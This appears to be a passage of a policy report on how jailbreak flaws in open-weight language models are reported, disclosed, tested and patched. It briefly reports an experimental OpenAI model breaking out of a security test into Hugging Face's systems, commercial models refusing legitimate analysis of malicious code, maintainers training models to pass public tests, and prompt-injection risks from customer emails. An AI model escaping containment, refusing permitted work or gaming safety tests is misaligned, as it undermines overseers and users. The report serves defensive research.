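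### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

The DEF CON participants knew to send their reports to a panel in the room. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when there is no such panel. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by developers, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

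Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that these systems existed. Those who did often had to fill in several forms about the same flaw, each with between seven and 53 fields.

| Feature | Systems that have it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Reporter can remain anonymous | 3 |
| Coordination with other organisations | 8 |
| A route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Guidance on reports involving child abuse images | 1 |

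The lack of anonymity could discourage people from reporting the worst flaws. A researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon may worry about admitting it to a company's lawyers. Child abuse images are a more serious problem because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Someone who discovers that an open image generator produces them would need to know this before filling in any form.

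Eight of the 12 systems provide for coordination, but companies seem to coordinate less in practice. Three of the eight systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects their models too.

Most of the systems also collect only the model's name, or leave other details to a free-text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact version and how the person accessed it. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products.

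An open-weight model needs an even more precise description. "OLMo" could mean any of dozens of checkpoints, a compressed copy or a model someone else derived from it, with or without the WildGuard filter. A useful report would give the model file's hash, the host if there is one, and any filter or system prompt in use. Otherwise the maintainer may test a different system, fail to reproduce the flaw and close the report.

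FLARE-AI, the website that Longpre and colleagues built in response, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the site directs the person to the proper authorities and does not take the report. Otherwise, the site shows only the relevant questions. Six are compulsory, and a full report can have up to 30 fields.

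The site then suggests recipients and sends the same report to each one the reporter selects, in a format other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI does not store the report, and the reporter can also download it and send it privately.

With FLARE-AI, one report of the jailbreak that someone posted for DeepSeek's V3.2 could have gone to both DeepSeek and CERT/CC, but neither would have had to act on it. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions of FLARE-AI with real flaws the researchers had found, but have not yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or faster fixes.

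FLARE-AI also has two gaps that matter for open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that pass from a model to its derivatives. They also consulted no Chinese developers, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. FLARE-AI can email a company that has made no commitment to it, but the company may not reply.

### Where to report a flaw in an open-weight model

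The survey covered two major maintainers of open-weight models, OpenAI and Google, and both have channels for reporting a model's behaviour. OpenAI has one form for harmful content and another for security vulnerabilities. Google's vulnerability reward programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Both companies' channels cover their own systems, but it is less clear how they would handle a report about gpt-oss or Gemma running on someone else's server with someone else's settings.

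Longpre and colleagues did not compare the reporting channels of Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. Most of what is known about these channels comes from individual cases. Meta received the Prompt Guard report through GitHub, DeepSeek has a security email address but may not treat jailbreaks as security issues, and Moonshot did not publicly answer the researcher who audited Kimi K3.

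Ai2 has technical contacts for its models, and the Olmo 3.1 page gives an email address for reporting errors in the model card. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure defines a flaw as a mismatch between a model and its card, so by that standard the address is a channel for reporting flaws. But the page doesn't explain what evidence Ai2 wants or what it will do with a report, which is what the DEF CON participants found hardest to work out.

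### Why developers keep reports private

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Part of the problem is getting reports to the right people, which a site like FLARE-AI can improve. It can do less about what companies do with the reports they receive. Developers who learn of a jailbreak usually keep the details to themselves, so hosts and rival developers may not hear of it until someone else discovers it. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* makes a related criticism, calling for OpenAI to be more open about how it acts on its red teams' findings.

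Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed public report can help attackers before anyone has fixed the flaw, as McGregor and colleagues acknowledge. Checking a report may require a company to reveal confidential data about how its model performs. Many reports are also wrong or trivial. The DEF CON panel had to treat each of its 200 reports as a small scientific paper. A company that promised to publish every submission would publish a lot of bad science.

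Longpre and colleagues suspect a less respectable reason, that companies don't want to help their competitors. None of the better reasons prevents a developer from privately warning another developer whose model has the same flaw. Software companies regularly give each other such warnings through CERT/CC.

Keeping a flaw secret is also harder to defend for an open-weight model, because companies running their own copies have to protect their users themselves, and the maintainer often doesn't know which companies to warn privately.

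### What the law requires

Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as a sign that incident reporting is becoming compulsory. The article requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A serious incident involves actual harm, so a jailbreak a researcher finds in testing would not normally count. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

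The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Their makers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, even if they release the weights. A sufficiently dangerous flaw in a very large open-weight model could therefore oblige its maintainer to act. These rules are unlikely to apply to the OLMo models because they are so small.

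No general US federal law requires maintainers to accept reports of flaws or fix them. The US AI Action Plan, which Longpre and colleagues also cite, is government policy rather than a law. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but an ordinary jailbreak would rarely qualify. Neither the EU nor the US requires a maintainer to answer a researcher who reports such a jailbreak, or to release a new checkpoint in response.

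## Whether users of an open model hear of a flaw and act on it

Maintainers rarely have to respond to a published jailbreak, so people running their own copies of a model often have to protect themselves. To do that, they need to know about the flaw, which they might learn of from the press, the model's page or the company that hosts it for them. If many of them then switched to another model, download figures might show it.

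### Press coverage

Journalists covered the first tests of R1, CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's models, and the British and American assessment of Kimi K3. Their stories usually name a company or a model family, but someone running a model needs to know which checkpoint the testers used. "R1" could mean the original, the revised version of May 2025, or one of six smaller models DeepSeek published with the original.

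Coverage can also make weak safeguards sound attractive. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* is about downloadable models that don't refuse requests. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes a case where refusals hindered legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

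There appears to be no survey of how many companies running open-weight models have heard about the flaws in them.

### Warnings on the models' own pages

Most people visit a model's page to download the files or copy the instructions for running them, so it is the obvious place for a warning. Dell's model hub for corporate customers reproduces the maintainers' model cards. In July and August 2026, four of the cards there omitted the flaws outsiders had found.

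| Model | Date of Dell's copy | Mentions outside findings | Links to an advisory | Names a safer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 28 July 2026 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April preview | 26 July 2026 | No | No | No; its successor was not out yet |
| Kimi K3 | 26 August 2026 | No | No | No; its successor was not out yet |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26 July 2026 | No | No | No |

R1's card still had no warning 18 months after Cisco's test. Dell's copies of the maintainers' pages may be out of date and could therefore lack a recent warning, but that is unlikely to explain such a long absence.

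The gpt-oss-20b card comes closest to warning users, because it links to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, which covers the company's own safety tests. But OpenAI published that document on the model's release day, before outsiders had tested the model. The gpt-oss-20b card also doesn't mention the gpt-oss-safeguard filters, which had been available for nine months.

DeepSeek already uses R1's page to warn about other faults. Dell Enterprise Hub's *deepseek-ai/deepseek-r1* includes DeepSeek's advice on which settings prevent endless repetition and how to stop the model from skipping its reasoning. DeepSeek could have described the jailbreak results in the same list and recommended a filter. In that list, DeepSeek also advises developers not to use a system prompt, where many would put their own safety rules.

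Moonshot's card for Kimi K3 discusses only its competitors' refusals. Moonshot's own coding test includes some security and safety tasks. The card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 refused three, and Claude Fable 5 refused one and switched to a fallback on 13. These figures help readers interpret the competitors' scores, but a customer can't tell from the card whether K3 refused any of the tasks.

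Meta released Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, in July 2024. According to NVIDIA's copy of the model card, it is a "static model", and Meta will release future versions "as we improve model safety with community feedback". Users could therefore learn from the card that any safety improvements would come in a different model, but not which later model to choose or which flaws it fixes.

Outsiders can sometimes propose additions to a model's page. One team asked to add the result of its test of long computer tasks to Kimi K3's Hugging Face page, and published complete records of the test so that others could check the score. A group like FAR.AI could propose adding a jailbreak result in the same way, though the page's maintainer would have less reason to welcome it.

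### What maintainers change after release

Hugging Face records each set of changes to a model's files as a commit. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, while the mean was 52.6 days. Maintainers evidently make most changes in quick succession, probably while still uploading the model, and return to a few models much later.

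A long list of commits doesn't necessarily mean someone is maintaining the model, because many of the longest lists came from programs that automatically uploaded a new copy at every step of training. The study is also three years old, and maintainers may behave differently now.

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), which covers 52,227 language models, reports that many maintainers prefer to put each release, even a minor one, in a separate repository. Someone who regularly checks the page of the model they downloaded could therefore miss a fixed version.

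DeepSeek released R1-0528, a revised version of R1, in May 2025. The revision must have had its own Hugging Face page, because in late 2025 the original's page showed no changes since 27 March. The original still had 1.21 million downloads a month then, at least five months after the revision came out. There seems to be no broader study of how long people keep using a checkpoint after its maintainer has released a better one.

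The edit histories of individual models suggest that maintainers change documentation and settings much more readily than weights. By October 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page had 17 commits. OpenAI had edited the documentation, the licence, a generation setting and the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training, but had not changed the weights since uploading them two months earlier. Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* lists similar edits to that Llama model up to March 2025.

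Changes to a template or setting can affect a model's answers even though the weights stay the same, so anyone checking whether a maintainer has changed a model should compare those files too. Many descriptions of these changes are as brief as "Update config.json" and give no reason. A user would have to compare the old and new files to find out whether an edit had anything to do with safety.

Users may not know whether to expect another version. One user asked in a discussion on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page whether the company would continue the gpt-oss family or considered it a one-time project. The question had no reply as of mid-July 2026.

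### Hosts and their customers

A host can warn its customers directly, as Prime Intellect did after an intruder replaced the copy of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on its servers. There is no public example of a host sending a similar warning in response to researchers jailbreaking the original model.

Hosts also keep adding models after unfavourable findings. NVIDIA began offering Kimi K3 on 20 August, four weeks after the British and American assessment, and described the model as ready for commercial use (NVIDIA, 2026). The company may have judged that the finding about K3's safeguards didn't matter for a trial service aimed at developers.

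By July 2026, Dell had marked R1 as "deprecated", a label it usually gives models because few people use them, according to Dell Enterprise Hub's *FAQ*. Customers can go on using deprecated models, though a cautious customer might take the label for a safety warning. The *FAQ* gives Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 as an example of a suitable move. Cisco's attacks on a Llama 3.3 model succeeded 87% of the time in longer conversations, so advice to choose the newer model would not be enough for a customer who wanted stronger safeguards.

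Customers can also get a safer model without hearing that it is safer. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) says that the August version of V4-Pro "supersedes the preview model". FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* recommends it for its improved performance, especially as an agent. Concordia AI found it substantially safer too, so anyone who upgraded for the performance also got better safeguards. Upgrading from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro would have had the opposite effect, because K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking.

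Moonshot should easily find Kimi K3's largest hosts. The model's licence says that a company selling access to K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially if the company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot could use these agreements to keep a list of people to notify about flaws. The public licence requires anyone who copies the model to pass on the copyright notice, but not to pass on safety warnings or install updates.

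Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that an American ban on dangerous open-weight models could work because most people get them from hubs and cloud companies that the law can reach. Those hubs and companies could also pass on warnings about flaws. Sending one advisory to Hugging Face and the ten largest hosts would probably reach more of a model's users than a newspaper article would.

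### Why download figures show so little

The available figures don't show published flaws driving users away. The model gpt-oss-120b was jailbroken on its first day, but a March 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues reports more than three million downloads a month, and DEV.co's *gpt-oss-120b* gives 4.3 million for a 30-day period that summer. CAISI and FAR.AI had both published poor results for DeepSeek's models by August 2026. That month, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese and open-weight.

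Use might have grown faster without the findings, so these figures don't show that users ignored them. CAISI also published figures on DeepSeek's growth, but released them with its September 2025 test results, so they can't show how users reacted to those results.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Dell used to supply some models packaged with the software that runs them. It has been replacing these packages with ones that fetch the weights from Hugging Face each time they start, which could raise a model's download count without adding users. But a host may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

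A model's download count is also split among copies. People can get R1 from DeepSeek's page or from other publishers' pages, such as Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1*, so a fall in downloads on one page may only mean that users have moved to another. OpenRouter avoids this problem by counting the text that models process, but a few companies running automated agents can account for a lot of text.

Timing also makes it hard to tell whether publishing a flaw reduces downloads. The investor Tunguz, who looked at R1's early downloads on Ollama, observed that interest in a model usually peaks early and then declines. Researchers also tend to test a prominent model soon after its release. Cisco published its R1 results within weeks, so any later fall in downloads could have been the normal decline, a reaction to the results or a move to a newer model.

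A host that offered two versions of a model at the same price could produce better evidence by counting each version's customers, instead of downloads, before and after someone published a flaw in one of them. It could also see whether the same customers switched. No host appears to have published such a comparison.

### How a derivative gets the flaw but not the warning

*One Leak Away* (2025) gives strong evidence that fine-tuned models inherit vulnerabilities to jailbreaks from the models they came from. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studies how fine-tuning weakens safeguards in public derivatives of popular small models, which range from coding assistants to models deliberately stripped of refusals. Companies that reuse these derivatives often don't know exactly how they were trained, but still have to decide whether to deploy, block or patch them. The paper proposes a patch that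 requires no retraining, so a company could apply it without waiting for the derivative's maker.

A warning about a model can fail to reach users of its derivatives. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct on answers generated by R1. In November 2025, Cisco published poor test results for the Llama model. R1's model card names Llama 3.3 as the parent, so a careful user of the derivative could have looked for tests of the parent and found Cisco's.

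Nobody had a duty to tell users about the flaw, though. DeepSeek's *Commit History* for the derivative lists nine changes after its release, all to documentation, labels or settings. By late 2025, DeepSeek had not changed the page since February, and the model had about 345,000 downloads a month.

A user who found Cisco's result still couldn't be sure that it applied to the derivative. Training on R1's answers might have strengthened or weakened the refusals that Meta had trained into Llama. The tests of R1 don't settle the question either, because R1 is about ten times as large and DeepSeek built it on a different base model. Since Llama and R1 both had poor results, the derivative is probably easy to jailbreak too, but it would need its own test.

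A fix to Llama 3.3 would reach users of DeepSeek's derivative only if Meta published a new version and DeepSeek repeated its fine-tuning on it. Anyone who had compressed the old derivative would then need to compress the new one.

Compressing a model changes it less than fine-tuning does, so a compressed copy is more likely to behave like the original. But its page may lack warnings added later to the original's page. Dell Enterprise Hub's *unsloth/gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* repeats instructions from OpenAI's card for the original model. If OpenAI added a warning to its card, someone would have to add it to the copy's page too. Positron AI's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* links to the original card for guidance on responsible use, so anyone who followed the link would see a new warning Meta added there.

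Figures on flagged models are a poor measure of how far jailbreaks spread. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found that 3,765 of its flagged models had a listed parent model, but only 57 of those parents were also flagged. It also traced one flagged model, distilbert-student, to 24 derivatives with 11,925 downloads in total. That model sorts text into categories and can't answer a harmful request, so the flags probably have more to do with unsafe files than with jailbreaks. Saving a model in a safer format deals with an unsafe file but doesn't make the model less likely to comply with harmful requests.

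### When a company can reasonably ignore a jailbreak

Some users may know about a jailbreak and sensibly do nothing. Suppose an engineering firm runs R1 on its own servers for staff to summarise technical reports. A jailbreak might let an employee get help with something dangerous, but the firm knows who its employees are and can log what they ask. An employee determined to get that help could also use another copy of R1 at home.

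Even a 100% attack success rate would give this firm little reason to switch models. Switching would take time, particularly if the firm had fine-tuned R1 on its own documents. A stricter model might also refuse legitimate work, as the American models did when Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its systems.

The argument holds only if the firm's own staff supply everything the model reads. If the firm lets the model summarise emails from customers, a stranger can hide instructions in one of them. R1-0528 did badly in CAISI's test of such attacks, and Cisco warns that attackers could use these weaknesses to obtain a company's confidential information.

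The software around the model determines what it can do with those instructions. Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, who sees much of the danger in software that lets a model open files or run code. A firm with good reason to ignore a jailbreak in January might therefore need to deal with it in June, after connecting the same checkpoint to its email.

The operator of a public chatbot has much less reason to ignore a jailbreak. Anyone can paste in a jailbreak copied from social media, and the operator may not know who they are. A shop with a customer service chatbot should at least test the published attack on it and consider adding a filter.

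Operators may not realise that maintainers expect this of them. Cisco quotes Meta as saying that it puts developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", but found that the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral AI did not address safety or security.

A company that publishes its own derivative also can't decide for its users that a jailbreak doesn't matter. It may have made the model for its own staff, but someone else could put it in a children's app. The company could at least name the parent checkpoint on the derivative's page and link to any published tests of that checkpoint, so that the app's developer would know what to check.

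## Proposals to tie model versions to safety tests

Links to published tests help an app developer only if the developer can tell which checkpoint the tests covered. Model names are a poor guide, since "R1" can mean several different checkpoints. Customers also could not tell from the name V4-Pro that a jailbreak posted for V3.2 would still work on it.

One remedy would be evaluation-linked versioning, in which a model's version number or release status depends on recorded results from specified tests, including tests for reported flaws. No one appears to have proposed a complete scheme for open-weight models, but most of the parts exist separately. Researchers have proposed clearer version numbers, tests made from old flaw reports, and small fixes that users could install without replacing a model. Hugging Face already stores test results alongside models.

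### What a model's version number means

Many software projects use semantic versioning, which gives each release a three-part number such as 2.4.1. A change in the first part means the update may break programs that depend on the software. A change in the second means the update adds features that shouldn't break anything. A change in the third means it fixes a bug, so someone using 2.4.1 can usually install 2.4.2 without much thought.

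In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode and colleagues examined how language models on the site are named and versioned. They found 196,211 language models in March 2024 and kept the 52,227 whose base model and size they could identify. Only 3,471 of these (6.64%) had a version such as "v2" or "v1.1" in their names. A sample of 384 names combined details such as the base model, size and purpose in 148 different ways.

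The weight files in these repositories had changed 524,419 times. The number of real new versions must be much lower, since a large model's weights are usually split across several files and some maintainers upload a copy at every stage of training. Even so, a model's name rarely shows that its weights have changed.

Version numbers didn't mean much even where maintainers used them. The team tried to compare a sample of numbered models with the version before or after, but couldn't find another version for more than half of them. Among the pairs it could compare, the weight files differed in size in 67% of major updates (such as v1 to v2) and 48% of minor ones (such as v1.1 to v1.2). The share of updates that changed the weights is probably higher, because retraining can change every parameter without changing the size of the file. The models' documentation mentioned 28 kinds of change between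 versions, including new licences, different training data and the carbon emissions from training, but none was a safety result.

Semantic versioning relies on a shared understanding of what users can expect from a program, such as which commands it accepts. Ajibode and colleagues point out that models have no equivalent, so nobody can say whether fine-tuning on new data counts as a major or a minor change. They propose separate fields on a model's page for its version, base model, size and training method, and tools that would suggest a version number based on what changed. The inputs they suggest for these tools include performance, data and architecture, but not safety tests.

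A safety fix would not fit well in the third part of a version number, because retraining a model can change its answer to any question. It makes more sense to use the number only to identify the checkpoint, and to put safety claims in a record attached to it.

### Turning reported flaws into tests

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the reporting process that hackers tried out on OLMo, includes two ideas that would help to fill in such a record. First, Cattell and colleagues want model cards to describe the whole system, including any filters. A language model's own card might warn that the model can produce hate speech, while the card for the full system says that a filter blocks it. Someone who downloads only the model could then see that it comes without the filter.

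The other idea, automatic verification, is to rerun the examples from accepted reports on later versions, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next. Software developers call this a regression test, and the V3.2 jailbreak would have made a good one for V4-Pro.

Cattell and colleagues also suggest adding the reported examples to the model's training data. This is a reasonable way to fix the flaw, but those examples can then no longer serve as a reliable test, because the model may learn to refuse them but still comply with close variations. The maintainer would need to train on some of the examples and keep the rest for testing.

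A maintainer could turn reports into tests with little retyping if they arrived in the machine-readable format that Longpre and colleagues designed for FLARE-AI.

### Storing results with the model

Hugging Face launched a feature called Community Evals in February 2026. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the page for a set of test questions can host a leaderboard, which automatically collects results from the pages of the models tested. Each result is a file in the model's repository, so the site records when someone added or changed it.

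Anyone can propose a test score for any model on Hugging Face. The company's *Hub documentation* describes labels that show where a score came from. A "community" label means that someone submitted the score and the maintainer has not merged it into the main page. A "verified" label means that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service. Verification makes it harder to invent a score, but it doesn't show that the test was good.

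A published score doesn't have to identify the checkpoint that was tested, because the only compulsory details are the test, the task within it and the score. A maintainer could replace the weights and leave the old score on the page, and readers would have to compare the dates of the two changes to notice. Requiring the hash of the tested files as well would solve this.

A model's author can also close other people's submissions or hide their results, according to EvalEval, a research coalition that works on AI testing. A maintainer could therefore keep an unwelcome jailbreak result off the model's Hugging Face page. EvalEval runs a separate collection, Every Eval Ever, which its *Introducing Evaluation Cards* page describes as a common format and community repository for test results. A copy there would remain available if the maintainer hid the result on Hugging Face.

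### Three ways to patch a model

A version record is most useful if it can link to a fix. For an open-weight model, the fix could be a retrained checkpoint, a small set of extra parameters called an adapter, or a learned prefix, which changes only what the model receives before each request. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

| Fix | Parameters the user downloads | What the user has to do |
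|---|---|---|
| Retrained checkpoint | About 7 billion | Replace the model and repeat any fine-tuning |
| Adapter | About 40 million | Load it alongside the model |
| Learned prefix | About 200,000 | Add it to the start of every input |

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers before processing it. A learned prefix is a series of extra lists that don't correspond to any real words. It works somewhat like a system prompt, except that training sets the numbers directly, without anyone writing the prompt in words.

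A fix released as an adapter or prefix leaves the original checkpoint unchanged, so the checkpoint's hash is the same whether or not the user has installed the fix. A version record would need to list the fix's hash too. The person running the model can also leave out the adapter or prefix, as they can with a companion filter.

### An experiment with learned prefixes

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained 50-item prefixes to make models less toxic, less biased about gender and more likely to refuse harmful requests. They trained each prefix in two stages, using a safer model as a reference. The first stage trained the prefix to make the original model reproduce the reference model's answers. The second used pairs of answers to train the prefix to favour the reference model's safe answer over the original's unsafe one. The first stage alone barely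 reduced toxicity, and the second alone made the text much less fluent.

The team tested refusals on three models that it had fine-tuned on harmless instructions. This fine-tuning had caused the models to answer most harmful requests. The team sent each model 320 requests from HarmBench, the collection Cisco had used on R1.

| Model | Attack success rate, no fix | With a written safety instruction | With the learned prefix |
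|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% |

The team also tried three kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful tasks. Every attack succeeded without the prefix and none succeeded with it. But one method had only five attempts per task, and Arif and colleagues say that stronger attacks remain an open question.

These perfect scores may be unreliable. The team used the same filter model, LlamaGuard-3, to select the training examples and to grade the results, so training may have tuned the prefix to that grader. The paper reports no test of needless refusals, and a prefix that made a model refuse everything would have scored just as well. It also gives each patched model the same fluency score as its reference model, to four decimal places. Two different models would almost never match so closely, and the sample answers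 from the two versions of Mistral differ in wording, so some of these figures may be mistakes.

The toxicity results are less perfect and easier to believe. The team generated 25 answers to each of a set of prompts known to elicit toxic text. Without a prefix, the three models gave at least one toxic answer to between 97% and 99% of the prompts. The prefix lowered this to 12.5% for Llama-2 and Aya-23 and to 45.8% for Llama-3. Elsewhere the paper gives 18.3% for Llama-2, 1.7% for Aya-23 and 23.3% for Llama-3, apparently from five answers per prompt. Fewer answers would explain the lower rates for Aya-23 and Llama-3 but not the higher one for Llama-2. Both sets of figures show a large improvement.

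### What the prefixes cost

Each prefix took about 1.7 hours of computing on a graphics chip, compared with about 96 for training the safer reference model. Distributing a prefix meant sending 4.71 megabytes instead of the full model's 13 gigabytes. A prefix slowed Llama-2 by 2.5% and reduced toxicity by 69%, while an adapter slowed it by 24% and reduced toxicity by 73%.

The effect on ordinary ability varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama-2 and Llama-3 lost less than one percentage point. Aya-23 fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its score on the computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%. The text also became less fluent by the paper's main measure. In one example from the gender bias test, a patched model was given the start of a sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. It continued both with almost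 the same description of a sociable person who enjoys travelling, which avoided gendered words but had nothing to do with either sentence.

Repairing several flaws at once was much harder. A prefix trained only on toxicity cut the share of prompts with a toxic answer from 100% to 43%. Training the same prefix further, first to reduce bias and then to refuse harmful requests, raised the share to 85%. Using separate prefixes together gave 93%, and averaging them gave 99%. The paper's conclusion presents joining prefixes as a simple way to handle several risks, but its figures contradict this. A maintainer that issued a new patch for each reported flaw would have to rerun all the earlier tests every time or risk undoing earlier fixes without noticing.

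Prefixes are attractive to users of open-weight models because the reference model can come from a different company. The team needed only that model's answers, not its weights. Learning from Aya-23 made Llama-2 less toxic than learning from a safer version of itself did. An outside group could therefore make a patch for a model whose maintainer had done nothing. However, the team trained a separate prefix for each model, so developers of derivative models would at least have to test the patch on their own versions.

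The experiment is probably most relevant to a developer who has accidentally weakened a model's refusals through fine-tuning, because the team used fine-tuning to create its vulnerable models. It is weaker evidence that a prefix would stop a new jailbreak of a model whose refusals otherwise work. The models were also much smaller than Kimi K3, with at most 13 billion parameters compared with its 2.8 trillion.

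### A constructed example of a version record

This invented example shows how the parts could fit together. After a maintainer releases version 1.0 of a model, a researcher reports a jailbreak. The maintainer draws 50 harmful requests at random from a large pool and combines each with the jailbreak. Version 1.0 gives harmful help in all 50 trials. The maintainer retrains the model and repeats the test on a candidate for version 1.1, which gives harmful help in none.

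Version 1.1 could still fail sometimes, even after passing all 50 trials. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all 50 is (1 − p)^50. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 17 attempts.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
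|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

The maintainer wants to show a rate below 1%, so it runs a new test with 299 trials, and the candidate again fails none. With one failure, the result would have missed the target. A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials. The maintainer has to choose between the two designs before starting, because otherwise it could keep adding trials until the results looked good by chance.

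A model that refused every request would also pass, so the maintainer runs two more tests. It sends both versions 300 harmless requests on similar subjects, such as how to store cleaning products safely. Version 1.0 refuses 6 of them and the candidate refuses 12. On a general exam, version 1.0 scores 71.0% and the candidate scores 70.6%. The maintainer had decided in advance to accept up to 15 needless refusals and a loss of up to one point on the exam, so it changes the candidate's status to "recommended" and publishes this record.

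| Field | Entry for version 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Files | Hashes of the weights, chat template and settings |
| Setup | No filter or system prompt |
| Test | Reported jailbreak, test version 2 |
| Result | 0 failures in 299 trials; upper bound just under 1% |
| Needless refusals | 12 of 300, up from 6 |
| Ordinary ability | 70.6%, down from 71.0% |
| Affected versions | 1.0; its derivatives are untested |
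| Remaining flaws | Reworded jailbreak worked in 9 of 50 trials |
| Tester and expiry date | Maintainer; expires after six months |

A hosting company could compute the hash of its copy, find that it was running version 1.0 and see that it was affected. It could also see that switching to version 1.1 would block exact copies of the published jailbreak but not reworded ones. The company could not learn this from the version number alone.

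### What a passed test can miss

Once a test is public, a maintainer can train a model to pass it without making the model much safer. Such training still helps if people share the jailbreak word for word. To learn whether the fix works beyond the published test, someone has to test the model on requests and rewordings that the maintainer has never seen.

Hidden tests are easier to run on open-weight models than on hosted ones. A tester who sends secret prompts to a company's API reveals them to the company, which could add them to its training data. With a downloaded checkpoint, the tester can run the test on their own computer and publish only the score. The test would still need new questions from time to time, because each published score gives the maintainer some information about which changes raise it.

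The upper bound in the example covers only requests like those in the pool, used with that particular jailbreak. An attacker who studied the new model and looked for another way in could succeed more often, as the nine successes with the reworded jailbreak show. A record could partly address this by reporting how much time or money a skilled tester needed to find a new attack, as FAR.AI did for four hosted models. That figure would also go out of date as attackers improved, but it would be more useful than a low failure rate against an old jailbreak.

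A maintainer can also pass a safety test by chance if it tests enough candidates. A model that fails 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing 50 trials in a row. If the maintainer trains and tests ten such candidates, there is a 55% chance that at least one passes. The record should therefore include the number of candidates tested, and the maintainer should test any candidate that passes on a new set of requests before releasing it.

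A grading program can mark safe answers as harmful or miss harmful ones. If it wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful, a perfect model has only about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a recorded failure, so people need to check every reported failure. Missed failures are harder to find because nobody has a reason to look at answers marked safe. If the grader misses one harmful answer in ten at random, the 1% bound rises only to about 1.1%. But if it misses a whole type of harmful answer, such as anything in a language it handles badly, the bound doesn't apply to that type. People should therefore also check a random sample of the passes, and the grader should not be the same program that selected the training data.

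### Who would run the tests and pay for them

Many people who publish models would not keep such records. Ajibode and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied lacked even a model card, which gives a basic description of the model. A student who uploads a derivative for a class project is unlikely to pay for 299 graded trials.

The trials themselves need not cost much, however. Cisco's assessment of R1 cost less than $50. Writing good test questions and having experts check the answers is more expensive, but maintainers could share that work. It makes sense to start with the most common families of base models, since the top 15 accounted for about 86% of the 52,227 models in the Hugging Face study. Testing the main checkpoints in those families would give many developers safety results for the model they built on, though it would not settle whether each derivative was safe.

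Maintainers benefit from good results, so outside testers would make the records more credible. The tester may need access before release, when the maintainer doesn't want to hand over the weights and the tester doesn't want to reveal the questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that both sides load their files into secure hardware, which runs the test and publishes a signed result to a public registry. Users can then check that the model they are using is the one that passed. In a prototype on Amazon's cloud, running a test this way cost 2.2 times as much as on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on graphics chips. This would be affordable for a few hundred short answers from a small model, but much less practical for a model the size of Kimi K3.

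The signature proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the questions were difficult or the grader was right, so users would still need to trust whoever designed the test. Once the weights are released, anyone with suitable hardware could repeat a public test on them, which is a much simpler check.

### Old checkpoints and expiry dates

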